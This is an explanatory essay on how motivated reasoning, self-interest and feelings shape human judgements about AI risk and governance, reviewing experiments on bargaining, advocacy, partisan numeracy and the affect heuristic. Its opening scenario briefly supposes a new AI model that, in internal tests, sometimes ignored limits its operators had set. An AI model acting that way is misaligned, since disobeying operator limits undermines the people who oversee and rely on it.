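# How emotion and self-interest influence human judgement about AI governance and risk

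## How feelings, wishes and interests can distort a judgement

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company rules for building, selling and using artificial intelligence. People who write or vote on these rules have to judge how likely AI systems are to cause harm and how much a rule would help. Firm measurements are scarce, so they rely heavily on judgement, and many of them have money at stake or strong feelings about the technology. Psychologists have studied for more than half a century how wishes and feelings alter what people believe, mostly on subjects such as health, politics and people's opinions of themselves. Most of the terms for describing these effects on judgements about AI come from that work.

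### A release decision and the people around it

Suppose a company has finished a new AI model that, in an internal test, sometimes ignored limits its operators had set. The safety team asks for a three-month delay, the sales team wants to keep the planned date, and the board has to choose.

The chief executive owns shares, and her company might lose customers to a rival during a delay. She has a self-interest in the answer, meaning a personal material stake such as pay, shares, a job or research funding. The head of the safety team also has one, but his favours delay, because a board that takes his warning seriously will probably enlarge his budget. A researcher at a charity that raises money by warning about AI has a self-interest too. A translator who expects the model to replace her would welcome any delay because it would protect her income. Her neighbour, whose job is secure, wants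 the delay because he thinks mass unemployment would damage the country. Political scientists call his reason a sociotropic concern, which is concern for how a policy affects society or the economy as a whole rather than oneself.

People can have an emotional stake as well as a financial one. If the company plans to retire its old model on release day, some users will grieve because they have an emotional attachment to it. An emotional attachment is a lasting bond to a person, thing or AI system whose loss causes distress. Other people dread the technology or find it thrilling.

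Some of these people have a duty to judge on someone else's behalf. A director who holds shares in a rival has a conflict of interest, because his private stake could influence a judgement he owes to the company. He has this conflict even though he may still judge the test correctly. Regulatory capture is a larger failure, in which an industry shapes the rules or the regulators to serve itself. If the chief executive tells the board to wait, and will lose her bonus as a result, she makes a statement against interest, which is a claim that goes against the speaker's own interests. Listeners tend to trust such a claim more, though the speaker may gain in other ways that they cannot see.

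A list of stakes like this one shows who might be biased, but it doesn't explain how a stake could distort a belief. Psychologists have proposed a fairly detailed mechanism for this.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, reads or weighs evidence. The standard account, the psychologist Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to be right whatever the answer is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. Evidence that supports what a person already believes or wants to be true is called congenial evidence.

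A person can want to judge accurately and also want to reach a particular conclusion. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, volunteers watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. The volunteers paid closer attention to that person and remembered more about them, as someone who wants an accurate picture would, but they also rated that person's character more favourably. A board member can likewise study a safety report carefully and still judge it too favourably.

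Wanting to be accurate helps in many cases. When experimenters told people that they would have to justify their judgements to others, people relied less on first impressions, but only if they heard this before seeing the evidence. This suggests that the goal changed how they took the evidence in. Wanting to be accurate did not give people a better method of reasoning if they didn't already have one.

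According to Kunda, people's wishes can distort their beliefs only within limits. People try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. In a 1959 experiment, people who had been talked into describing a dull task as very enjoyable later rated it at 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5. Their opinion had moved towards what they had said, but fell well short of it. In another study, extraverts who learned that introversion helps people succeed rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as extraverts.

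The account therefore predicts that a wish will shade a judgement rather than produce a belief that plainly contradicts the evidence. The chief executive could hardly persuade herself that the new model was ready if it had wiped a customer's records in every trial, but she could do so more easily if it had misbehaved in three runs out of two hundred. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research since Kunda, reports that the bias seems most common where information is ambiguous and easy to distort. Much of the evidence about AI's risks is of that kind, which is a reason to expect the bias in judgements about them, whichever side of the argument people want to be right.

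### Where a wish can enter

Take the chief executive, who hopes the model is safe, and the charity's researcher, who has staked his reputation on its being dangerous.

Feelings and interests can distort a judgement from the start, by shaping the search for evidence. The executive may ask for a briefing from the engineers who think the fault is minor, while the researcher may collect incident reports and never look at the deployments where nothing went wrong. Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that people on average prefer information that agrees with their views. One study found the same preference among clinical psychologists making diagnoses, so professional training doesn't always prevent it. But results vary a lot between studies, and some people seek out the other side's material, often to work out how to answer it.

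People have more freedom in how they interpret a figure. Suppose an executive and a researcher both read that a model disobeyed in three runs out of two hundred. The executive may compare that figure with the failures of rival models, which makes it look respectable, while the researcher may compare it with a model that never disobeys. Experiments have found that people switch standards in this way when judging politicians, comparing those they dislike with how politicians should behave and those they like with how other politicians actually behave.

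People's wishes can also affect how much weight they give a result, by changing how closely and in what way they scrutinise it. They tend to accept welcome findings quickly and search unwelcome ones for flaws. A company that reruns a safety test only when the model fails it will end up with too many passes, even if each rerun is honest. Hutmacher and colleagues regard this biased evaluation of evidence as the clearest and most studied form of motivated reasoning. How people search for evidence is harder to interpret, because a motivated person may either avoid unwelcome material or pore over it.

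Kunda's theory centred on memory. She proposed that wishes influence which facts come to mind, and she could point to experiments in which people who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster. Later evidence gives this part of the theory weaker support. The meta-analysis that Hutmacher and colleagues cite found better memory for congenial information, but the overall effect was small and uneven, and more recent work suggests that selective memory often plays no prominent role. Researchers also dispute whether people revise their beliefs more readily after good news than after bad. Some think the apparent asymmetry comes from the design of the experiments.

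### Lies, feelings and preferences

Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that the motivated reasoner believes what she says. She keeps up what psychologists call an "illusion of objectivity", not noticing that she has consulted only part of what she knows, or that with a different wish she could have justified the opposite conclusion. Because she is sincere, penalties for false statements, which may deter a liar, give her little reason to change her mind.

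Feelings can also distort a judgement without any desired conclusion. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by how good or bad one feels about it. Someone whom AI fills with dread may rate its dangers as high although he would dearly love them to be low. Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is rating an outcome as more likely because one wants it, and in his case it would push the estimate down. Dread and hope can therefore pull the same person in opposite directions, and an overall estimate will not reveal how strong either was. (The experiments behind the affect heuristic mostly concern other technologies.)

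A preference is different again, and people often mistake it for a bias. Let *p* be the chance that a delay would prevent some serious harm, *H* the size of that harm as a given person counts it, and *C* what the delay costs that person. Setting everything else aside, she will favour the delay if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose the executive and the translator both put the probability of harm, *p*, at 0.05 and the size of the harm, *H*, at 100, so the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is 5. The delay would cost the executive 8, which is more than 5, so she opposes it. It would let the translator keep her job for another three months, so her cost, *C*, is negative and she favours the delay at any value of *p*. They disagree only about what to do. A worker who wants AI regulated so that they can keep their job need not hold any false belief, and neither need an investor who wants it left unregulated. Motivated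 reasoning would instead distort *p*, for example if the executive talked herself down to 0.01 or the translator talked herself up to 0.3.

Self-interest can corrupt a decision without changing any beliefs. This matters for people who have a duty to exercise judgement on behalf of others. A regulator who estimates *p* correctly but then decides according to his own career prospects has failed in that duty, even though he has made no error of fact.

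We therefore learn little about bias from an answer to "should the government regulate AI more strictly?", because the answer combines *p*, *H* and *C*. Researchers can ask about them separately. In a study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then graded the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its result and some not. Both the belief and the support contributed to bias in the grades. This probably separates belief from support about as well as a questionnaire can, but a person may still believe that a policy works because she supports it, in which case her wish has already influenced the answer that was meant to exclude it.

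### Why bias is hard to prove

In the 1970s, critics argued that prior expectations could explain the results of every experiment on self-serving beliefs. For example, a student who credits her talent for a good mark and blames bad luck for a poor one may be flattering herself, or she may be drawing a sensible conclusion from a history of good marks.

The modern form of the objection uses Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds it reads

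prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the new model will cause serious harm if the company releases it on time, and an outside laboratory reports a failure in its own tests. Such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is three.

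An optimist starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. A pessimist starts at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and moves to 12 to 1, about 0.92. Both have followed the rule exactly, but their probabilities are still almost 0.5 apart, and the optimist still thinks the model will probably do no serious harm. An onlooker could easily accuse one of complacency and the other of panic, but nothing in how they treated the report would justify either charge. Three independent reports of the same strength, instead of one, would bring them closer together, to about 0.87 and 0.99.

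Suppose another reader also starts at 0.2 but badly wants the release to go ahead. He finds a reason to treat the report as worthless, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, and stays at 0.2. Ten more reports would not move him if he dismissed them all. A motivated pessimist can do the same. If a reassuring report is three times likelier when the model is harmless, someone at 0.8 ought to come down to about 0.57, but a campaigner who dismisses it stays at 0.8. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* locates the fault in the likelihood ratio, the middle term of the equation. An unbiased reader sets this ratio by criteria that tend towards the truth. Under confirmation bias the reader's prior belief sets it, and in politically motivated reasoning the reader's political leanings do.

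A person with no wish either way might also stay at 0.2. She may have followed the laboratory for years and know that it reports failures as often for safe models as for dangerous ones. A likelihood ratio of 1 is then correct, and her numbers are identical to the motivated reader's. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proved a general version of this. In a natural model of belief formation, anyone influenced by a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold identical beliefs after any signal. Comparing how people with different priors or party loyalties respond to information therefore cannot detect motivated reasoning. For the same reason, being able to explain someone's beliefs as the product of impeccable reasoning is no evidence that he had no motive.

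Most of the familiar experiments have this problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examined two common designs. In one, participants read about a study whose methods stay the same but whose conclusion is either welcome or unwelcome to them. In the other, they read the same information endorsed by either their own side or the opposing one. Either change alters more than the participant's motive. A surprising conclusion gives a reader some reason to suspect the method, and an endorsement from people the reader has found reliable gives some reason to believe the information.

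*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes one type of experiment that avoids this objection. Participants first give a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message, which may be false, saying that the answer is higher or lower. Since they consider both messages equally plausible, they have no honest reason to trust one more than the other. Yet they tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they liked. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, though news about AI seldom comes in such a simple form.

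Little and Nunnari varied the order of information to test whether wishes affect how people read. The order in which facts arrive should not affect a Bayesian's final belief. But if a wish affects how people read, it should matter whether they acquire it before or after reading. They took real ballot propositions from recent American elections and gave participants reasons for or against them. In the first experiment, participants also learned which party's politicians had endorsed the proposition, either before or after they saw the reasons. The endorsements had a large effect on how people said they would vote, more than twice that of a favourable reason, but the effect was no larger when the endorsements came first. The experiment therefore found no evidence that partisan loyalty changed how participants read the reasons.

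In the second experiment, participants all read the same information and were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. A direct test of whether participants better remembered facts that favoured their side gave small and statistically insignificant results, so selective attention while reading seems the more likely cause. Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If they are right, the people whose reasoning most needs scrutiny in a dispute over AI are those who argue about it for a living, including the industry's professional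 critics as well as its lobbyists.

### Why a biased belief can last

Mistaken beliefs often persist even though acting on them does harm. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, explain this by treating beliefs as goods that people value for their own sake, accepting some errors in return. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, points out that most psychological theories of motivated reasoning are stated only in words. An advantage of the economic version is that it specifies what the believer gains and loses.

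The model has three periods. In period 0, a person receives good or bad news and either stores it correctly or distorts it, for example by forgetting bad news or remembering it as ambiguous. In period 1, she lives with the resulting belief and acts on it. In period 2, she learns the truth and bears the consequences. Denying bad news makes period 1 more pleasant than accepting it would, but it leads to worse decisions and so to a worse period 2. The pleasant belief may also be useful, because confidence helps people persevere with long projects and someone who has convinced herself finds it easier to convince others. Being able to convince others is very useful to a founder who must raise money for an AI company, or a campaigner who must raise money to warn about AI.

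In this model, people deny bad news in two main ways. They can avoid learning it, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they decline a free and accurate test, or they can learn it but fail to see what follows from it. A company's leaders avoid bad news if they never commission a test whose result might require them to delay.

On this view, people are more likely to hold a motivated belief when being wrong does them little harm, even if it harms others. Suppose that believing AI to be harmless gives a voter 1 unit of comfort, and that the wrong AI policy would do her 10,000 units of harm. If her vote has one chance in a million of deciding the policy, her mistaken belief does her on average 0.01 units of harm through its effect on policy, a hundredth of the comfort it gives her. The same reasoning applies to a voter who enjoys the drama of believing that AI will destroy the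 world. When many voters make such errors, the combined harm to the electorate can be very large, even though each voter's own error does her almost none.

The chief executive's case is less clear. Her decision settles the matter, so an error should have serious consequences for her. But much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people, while she would soon benefit from an early one. The model alone therefore can't be used to predict whether voters or executives will be more biased. Voters lose almost nothing by holding a false belief but seldom gain much from it either. Executives stand to gain a lot, and may face lawsuits and lost reputation if the harm is quick and traceable. That restraint weakens if the harm would be slow or hard to trace. It weakens equally for someone who forecasts a catastrophe several decades away, since period 2 may arrive after his career has ended.

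Evidence conflicts on whether intelligence protects people from bias, which matters for AI because many of the most influential people in the debate are very able. Bénabou and Tirole hold that educated and analytically able people are often better at explaining away unwelcome evidence. They cite experiments in which people who scored high on reasoning tests did worse than others on charged subjects such as climate change and gun control. *Bayesian or biased?*, a later study, compared people's revised political beliefs with what Bayes' rule required of them, and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to that benchmark. The later study used the better measure because it compared beliefs with a correct answer, so the claim that intelligence makes bias worse looks doubtful.

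In the model, someone who knows that she tends to forget bad news discounts her optimism somewhat, but she remains too optimistic as long as she cannot recover what she forgot. Bénabou and Tirole argue that colleagues can make this worse instead of correcting it, because shared distortions amplify one another until a whole firm or country ignores a serious risk. They mention the American housing booms, when surveys in 1988 and 2003 found that about 90 percent of homeowners expected prices in their city to rise over the next several years. The example fits the theory, but homeowners with no wish for higher prices could have given the same answer if they simply assumed that prices would keep rising.

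## Experiments on judgement with a personal stake

Experimenters can separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believed by randomly assigning who stands to gain from an answer. The groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so prior beliefs cannot explain a later disagreement between them. The true answer is the same for both groups, so at least one must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

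In an early experiment, Messick and Sentis (1979) told some participants that they had worked ten hours while another person worked seven, and told the others the reverse. The seven-hour worker got $25, and participants said what the ten-hour worker deserved. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that participants who were told they had worked the ten hours answered $35.24 on average, and the others $30.29. Self-interest shifted the average by about $5, but a fair wage, unlike a court's award, has no agreed correct value to compare the answers with.

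### Plaintiffs and defendants

Much of the later work uses a single lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. A judge who had read the file awarded $30,560. Babcock and colleagues gave the same 27 pages of testimony to 98 business students in pairs, and randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before bargaining, each student predicted the judge's award, and earned money or course credit for coming close. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in the game's money. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

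The students were rewarded for accurate predictions, so they had good reason to state what they believed. Even so, in the 26 pairs who bargained without further instructions, the plaintiffs predicted $21,783 more than the defendants on average, a gap of about 70 percent of the award, although both sides had read identical pages. About a third of these pairs failed to settle. The other pairs first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, and their predictions were much closer together, which suggests that students normally gave those weaknesses too little thought.

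Across both groups, the pairs that settled had differed by an average of $6,562 in their predictions, and the pairs that did not settle had differed by $41,800. This does not by itself show that biased predictions prevented agreement, because a stubborn person might both predict an extreme award and refuse to compromise.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same three researchers and the economist Colin Camerer, addresses this problem by changing only when participants learned their roles. Half the pairs learned them before reading the file. The other half read the file, predicted the award, and learned their roles just before bargaining. Everyone had a stake while bargaining, but only the first group had one while reading. About 28 percent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with about 6 percent of the others. Because the pairs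 were assigned to the two groups at random, stubbornness could not explain the difference.

After bargaining, the students also rated how much weight a judge would give to sixteen arguments, eight for each side. Autor's (2006) lecture notes on these experiments, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explain that the design was based on the hypothesis that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once it is made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Little and Nunnari's finding that participants were more swayed by an assigned side when they knew it before reading is consistent with this explanation.

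The direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. When Hippel and Hoeppner compared the two results statistically, the hypothesis of no effect received most of the credibility. They still judged the replication a success, because the results pointed the same way and because the weight participants gave to the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect on settlement. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because those weights were not randomly assigned. The original figures are probably too high to be a reliable measure of how strongly a stake biases people.

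### Taking a side without gaining from it

A plaintiff in these experiments has both a side and a financial interest in the outcome. Lawyers also have a side, but in some experiments they gain nothing if it wins, so researchers can see how being on a side affects judgement without a financial interest.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise on a real appeal about insider trading. Students in groups of three played the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer and a judge. In most of the classes, they learned their roles on the day, read a short summary for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for ten. An anonymous survey of the 391 students then asked who would win in the Supreme Court. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those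 who had argued for the defendant. The judges fell in between. So less than an hour of arguing a side, without pay, changed the share predicting a government victory by over 30 percentage points.

This bias may not come from wanting a particular outcome. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because other experiments found that the bias persists after the role ends, when the advocate no longer has a stake in the outcome. People may instead tidy mixed evidence into a consistent story as they prepare a case, and then find that story the easiest to recall. The forecast is equally wrong either way, but the cause matters to anyone trying to remove the bias. Selling one's shares would remove a financial motive but do little about arguments rehearsed for years.

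Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the effects of money and role separately. They put 112 people into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a company, and each of the two had an agent to advise them on the price. All four read the same material. The agents first gave advice that both the buyer and the seller would see. Then they gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent earned an extra $3 for a private estimate within $3 million of that figure.

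The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if the price moved in their client's favour, and some depended on the client to reward them with more business later. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even agents with a flat fee were biased, although they gained nothing by favouring their client and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

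Money may still bias people. Only 56 of the participants were agents, so each combination of role and pay had about nine, and a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone unnoticed. The sums were also tiny. The result does show that people can have a sizeable bias without a financial stake. An employee who owns no shares in an AI company may take its side simply because she has spent her days arguing for it, and an unpaid volunteer in a campaign against the company may side with the campaign for the same reason.

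In a second experiment with another 112 people, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat fee. Some agents never met their clients, while others spent a few minutes exchanging details with them, such as home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private values than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and meeting the client did not significantly change the gap.

The agents had some idea that they were biased, but badly underestimated how much. In the first of these experiments, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the second, 57 percent of agents bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 percent of the estimates were. Someone who sincerely says that an interest has not affected his judgement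 may therefore be unable to tell whether it has.

### Voters with shares

A stake can also change people's judgement by making them notice something true. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, while a control group got no assets. Jha and Shayo (2019) report in *Valuing Peace* that the treatment moved votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process.

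The investors had no direct financial reason to vote this way, since one vote could hardly affect the price of a small holding. They had become less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. This change could be a bias in favour of whatever helps the market, but it could equally be an improvement in judgement if people who had never followed share prices had underestimated those risks. The experiment can't show which it is because, unlike the lawsuit, it has no correct answer to compare with people's beliefs.

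The same doubt applies to a legislator who buys shares in a chip maker and then becomes more wary of export controls. His change of mind could mean that he learned how much the controls cost or that he talked himself into a convenient view.

### Political identity

Psychologists disagree about whether money distorts reasoning in its own right. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a proposal that a specific interest distorts a person's reasoning only to the extent that it involves their sense of identity. On this view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee mainly because drinking it has become part of his identity. They consider the proposal plausible but untested in general, and point to signs of motivated reasoning in simple learning tasks unrelated to identity.

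Identity is harder to study than money because experimenters cannot randomly assign someone to be a conservative. Researchers can, however, randomise the evidence people see. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it implied. In one version, the table described patients who had or had not used a new cream for a skin rash.

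| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Judging by the largest number alone, the cream seems to work. The correct answer comes from comparing proportions. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (75 percent) improved, compared with 107 of the 128 (84 percent) who did not use it, so patients did better without it. Another version used the same numbers to describe whether crime rose or fell in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column labels at random to vary whether the correct answer favoured gun control.

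More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by about 45 percentage points among people with high numeracy and 25 among people with low numeracy. Kahan and colleagues inferred that skilled reasoners use their skill only when they dislike the obvious reading of a result.

Tappin and colleagues' objection applies to the first half of that finding. Someone with good grounds for thinking that bans reduce crime may sensibly recheck her arithmetic if a glance at the table suggests the opposite.

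The second half, that numeracy makes the bias worse, made the study famous but has not held up well. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and did not reproduce the extra bias among numerate people. Together with the finding in *Bayesian or biased?* that analytic thinkers revise their beliefs more correctly than others, this leaves little support for the idea that ability makes partisans more biased.

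To show that people respond too little to a fact, a researcher needs a standard for how much they should respond. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) let participants set that standard themselves. They surveyed 2,000 Americans, each on five of nine political subjects. On climate change, for instance, participants first guessed how many of the past 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record. One group then gave their opinion on a related question, such as whether the government should take strong action. A second group learned the true figure, 19, before answering. A third group, who were not told the true figure, said what they would think if it were 19.

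People who considered the figures as hypothetical said that their opinions would be noticeably different, but people who learned that the same figures were true gave opinions statistically indistinguishable from those of the group that was not given the figures. This gap between hypothetical and actual opinion change came mostly from facts that were unwelcome to the participant's party, and it occurred in both parties. Republicans greatly underestimated the number of hot years, and Democrats greatly overestimated the share of people killed by police who were black, which was 26.4 percent in the *Washington Post*'s records.

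Lilley and Wheaton avoided a common problem with such comparisons by asking participants to guess the figure NASA reports, and then telling them that figure. A participant who distrusted NASA could therefore still accept it as an accurate account of NASA's records. The shortfall was significant in five of the nine subjects when they analysed each separately.

When participants in the hypothetical group later learned that the figure was true, they mostly kept to their earlier answer. On a closely related question they had not answered in advance, nearly the whole shortfall returned. A week later, it had partly returned on the original question too. If participants had simply misjudged how much a fact would matter to them, we would not expect answering one question in advance to reduce the shortfall so much on that question and so little on the related one.

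Even so, the design may overstate the bias. People in the hypothetical group considered three different values of the same figure in turn, which may have encouraged them to treat it as important. They also had to accept the figure for the sake of argument, whereas people who heard a true figure could suspect that the researchers had picked it to make a point. And many of the questions were about what the government should do. A person can learn that the rich pay more of the income tax than she thought and still want them to pay more, without any error of reasoning. The experiment is strong evidence that people overrate their own openness to unwelcome facts, but weaker evidence of how far their beliefs about those facts are wrong.

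### Officials, auditors and lawyers

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Politicians, civil servants and specialists set the rules for AI, and their training or their duty to decide for others might make them more careful.

Politicians have taken part in table-reading tests similar to Kahan's. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to compare user satisfaction with two providers of a service. Some saw the providers under neutral labels, while others saw that one was public and the other private, a distinction that divides left from right. The numbers had a correct reading either way. With the political labels, politicians tended to misread results that went against their attitude to private provision. Giving them more evidence made matters worse, because their prior attitudes then had more influence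 on their answers. Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, again found the bias in politicians as well as in the public, and the politicians proved harder to correct. (A German experiment has since adapted this kind of table to AI.)

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development, whose job was to give impartial advice based on evidence. The staff read a table of numbers less accurately when it was about minimum wages than when it was about a skin cream, and their errors were in line with their ideology.

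Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them and half to imagine working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts in 29 percent of cases and the second in 21 percent, a modest but statistically significant difference. When the auditors worked out the correct figures for themselves, the difference between the groups was not significant.

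These auditors had particular reason to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their employer in the exercise was also imaginary, so an auditor whose bonus depends on keeping a real client might show a larger bias.

Neither age nor years of experience affected how often the auditors approved the accounts. But this comparison measures how strict they were overall, and their average age was only 29, so it doesn't settle whether the client's influence shrinks over a career.

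Evidence about experienced lawyers comes mostly from real cases. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reviews a study by Kiser and colleagues of 2,000 civil trials in California. Plaintiffs had turned down an offer better than the eventual verdict in 61 percent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made the same mistake in only 24 percent of cases, but it cost them $1.14 million on average. Lawyers with more years in practice or degrees from higher-ranked law schools had similar error rates.

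The raw figures exaggerate the bias because the study covered only disputes that went to trial, leaving out every case in which both sides judged well and settled. Verdicts are also uncertain, so even an unbiased lawyer will sometimes refuse an offer and then do worse at trial. These problems have less effect on the comparison between more and less experienced lawyers, which provides no evidence that practice helps.

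Babcock and colleagues explain why experience might not remove the bias. A negotiator would have to notice the bias and then correct for it. If she loses a case that she expected to win, she can blame the judge, and she would need many such defeats before she suspected her own judgement. Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough either. In the researchers' earlier experiments, people who learned about it expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves.

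Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students to one side of an injury case and measured how strongly each preferred a definite answer to an ambiguous one. Those with the strongest preference were the most biased towards their own side, both when predicting the verdict and when judging a fair settlement. People's dislike of ambiguity may therefore predict their bias better than their credentials do. The experiments and the trial records give no good evidence that expertise or public office protects people from bias, at least when they judge ambiguous evidence with a side to defend. The evidence that experts are more biased than other people is also weak, and comes mainly from the Danish politicians.

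### Long careers, large fortunes and AI

None of these experiments lasted long enough to resemble a career. Spamann's students were somewhat less biased when they had known their role for five days rather than half an hour. But the five-day students had also read a much longer extract from the court's opinion, and classes were not randomly assigned to the longer preparation. In a moot court, a mock appeal in which law students argue an assigned side, Eigen and Listokin (2012) found the same bias after a median of more than 30 hours' work. We can infer little from either result about the effect of twenty years in one industry or campaign, during which a person also acquires friends, a reputation and a salary that depend on her side.

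People's existing opinions can also affect which work they take. Practising lawyers predict outcomes that favour their clients, but some will have taken a case because they thought it was strong. Similarly, one researcher may join an AI company because he already believes its products are safe enough, while another may join a safety organisation because she is already alarmed. Their opinions would differ even if neither employer influenced them. Laboratory experiments rule out this explanation by assigning roles at random, but for the same reason they cannot measure how much of the disagreement between real companies and their critics comes from people choosing work that fits their views.

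Nobody can extrapolate from experiments with stakes of a few dollars to a founder's shares, which can make a convenient answer more appealing and a wrong one more costly. No researcher has offered, or could afford to offer, a sum that would matter to a billionaire. Rewards for accuracy have so far done little to reduce bias. Stark and Milyavsky describe an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students prepared one side of a criminal case and could earn 100 euros by correctly predicting the court's ruling. The offer did not reduce their bias.

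The questions in these experiments also had answers that someone could look up, such as a judge's award, a professors' valuation or the proportions in a table. Litigators eventually find out what the court decided, though they seem to learn little from it. People who forecast the effects of AI decades ahead don't get even that feedback.

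## Experiments on feelings and the perceived risk of technology

People with no financial stake in a technology and no side to argue for may still like or dislike it. Psychologists have run experiments to test whether such feelings change how dangerous people think the technology is. The experiments mostly covered nuclear power, chemicals and food additives, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI.

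### Why useful things seem safe

People tend to see riskier activities and technologies as less beneficial. They typically rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the opposite. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship*, found this pattern with two different measures, and found that it was associated with a person's overall opinion of the activity.

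The pattern is puzzling because a thing's risk and its benefit are usually separate facts. Roller blades are fun, and someone wearing them can roll into traffic, but neither fact implies the other. Across many activities, we might even expect risk and benefit to rise together, since a society will tolerate a dangerous activity if it is useful and will probably ban it if it is not. This expectation rests on an argument, though, not on measurements of actual risks and benefits. Cigarettes are an exception because they are legal but dangerous and not very useful, so people who rate them as dangerous and not very useful are not mistaken.

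One explanation is the affect heuristic. People may judge how risky nuclear power is by how they feel about it, because that is an easier question to answer. If they judge its benefits the same way, a person who dislikes nuclear power will call it both risky and useless.

Alhakami and Slovic could not rule out an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. Someone who thinks a pesticide is fairly dangerous but very useful might subtract its usefulness from its danger when asked about risk, and subtract its danger from its usefulness when asked about benefit. The two ratings would then move in opposite directions.

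### Rushed judgements

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to separate these explanations by putting people under time pressure. Feelings arise faster than people can work out a net figure, so time pressure should strengthen the pattern if it comes from feelings and, if anything, weaken it if it comes from subtraction.

In the experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. A randomly chosen half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen, and the rest had no time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students. A correlation of −1 would mean that the ratings moved in exactly opposite directions, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no linear relation.

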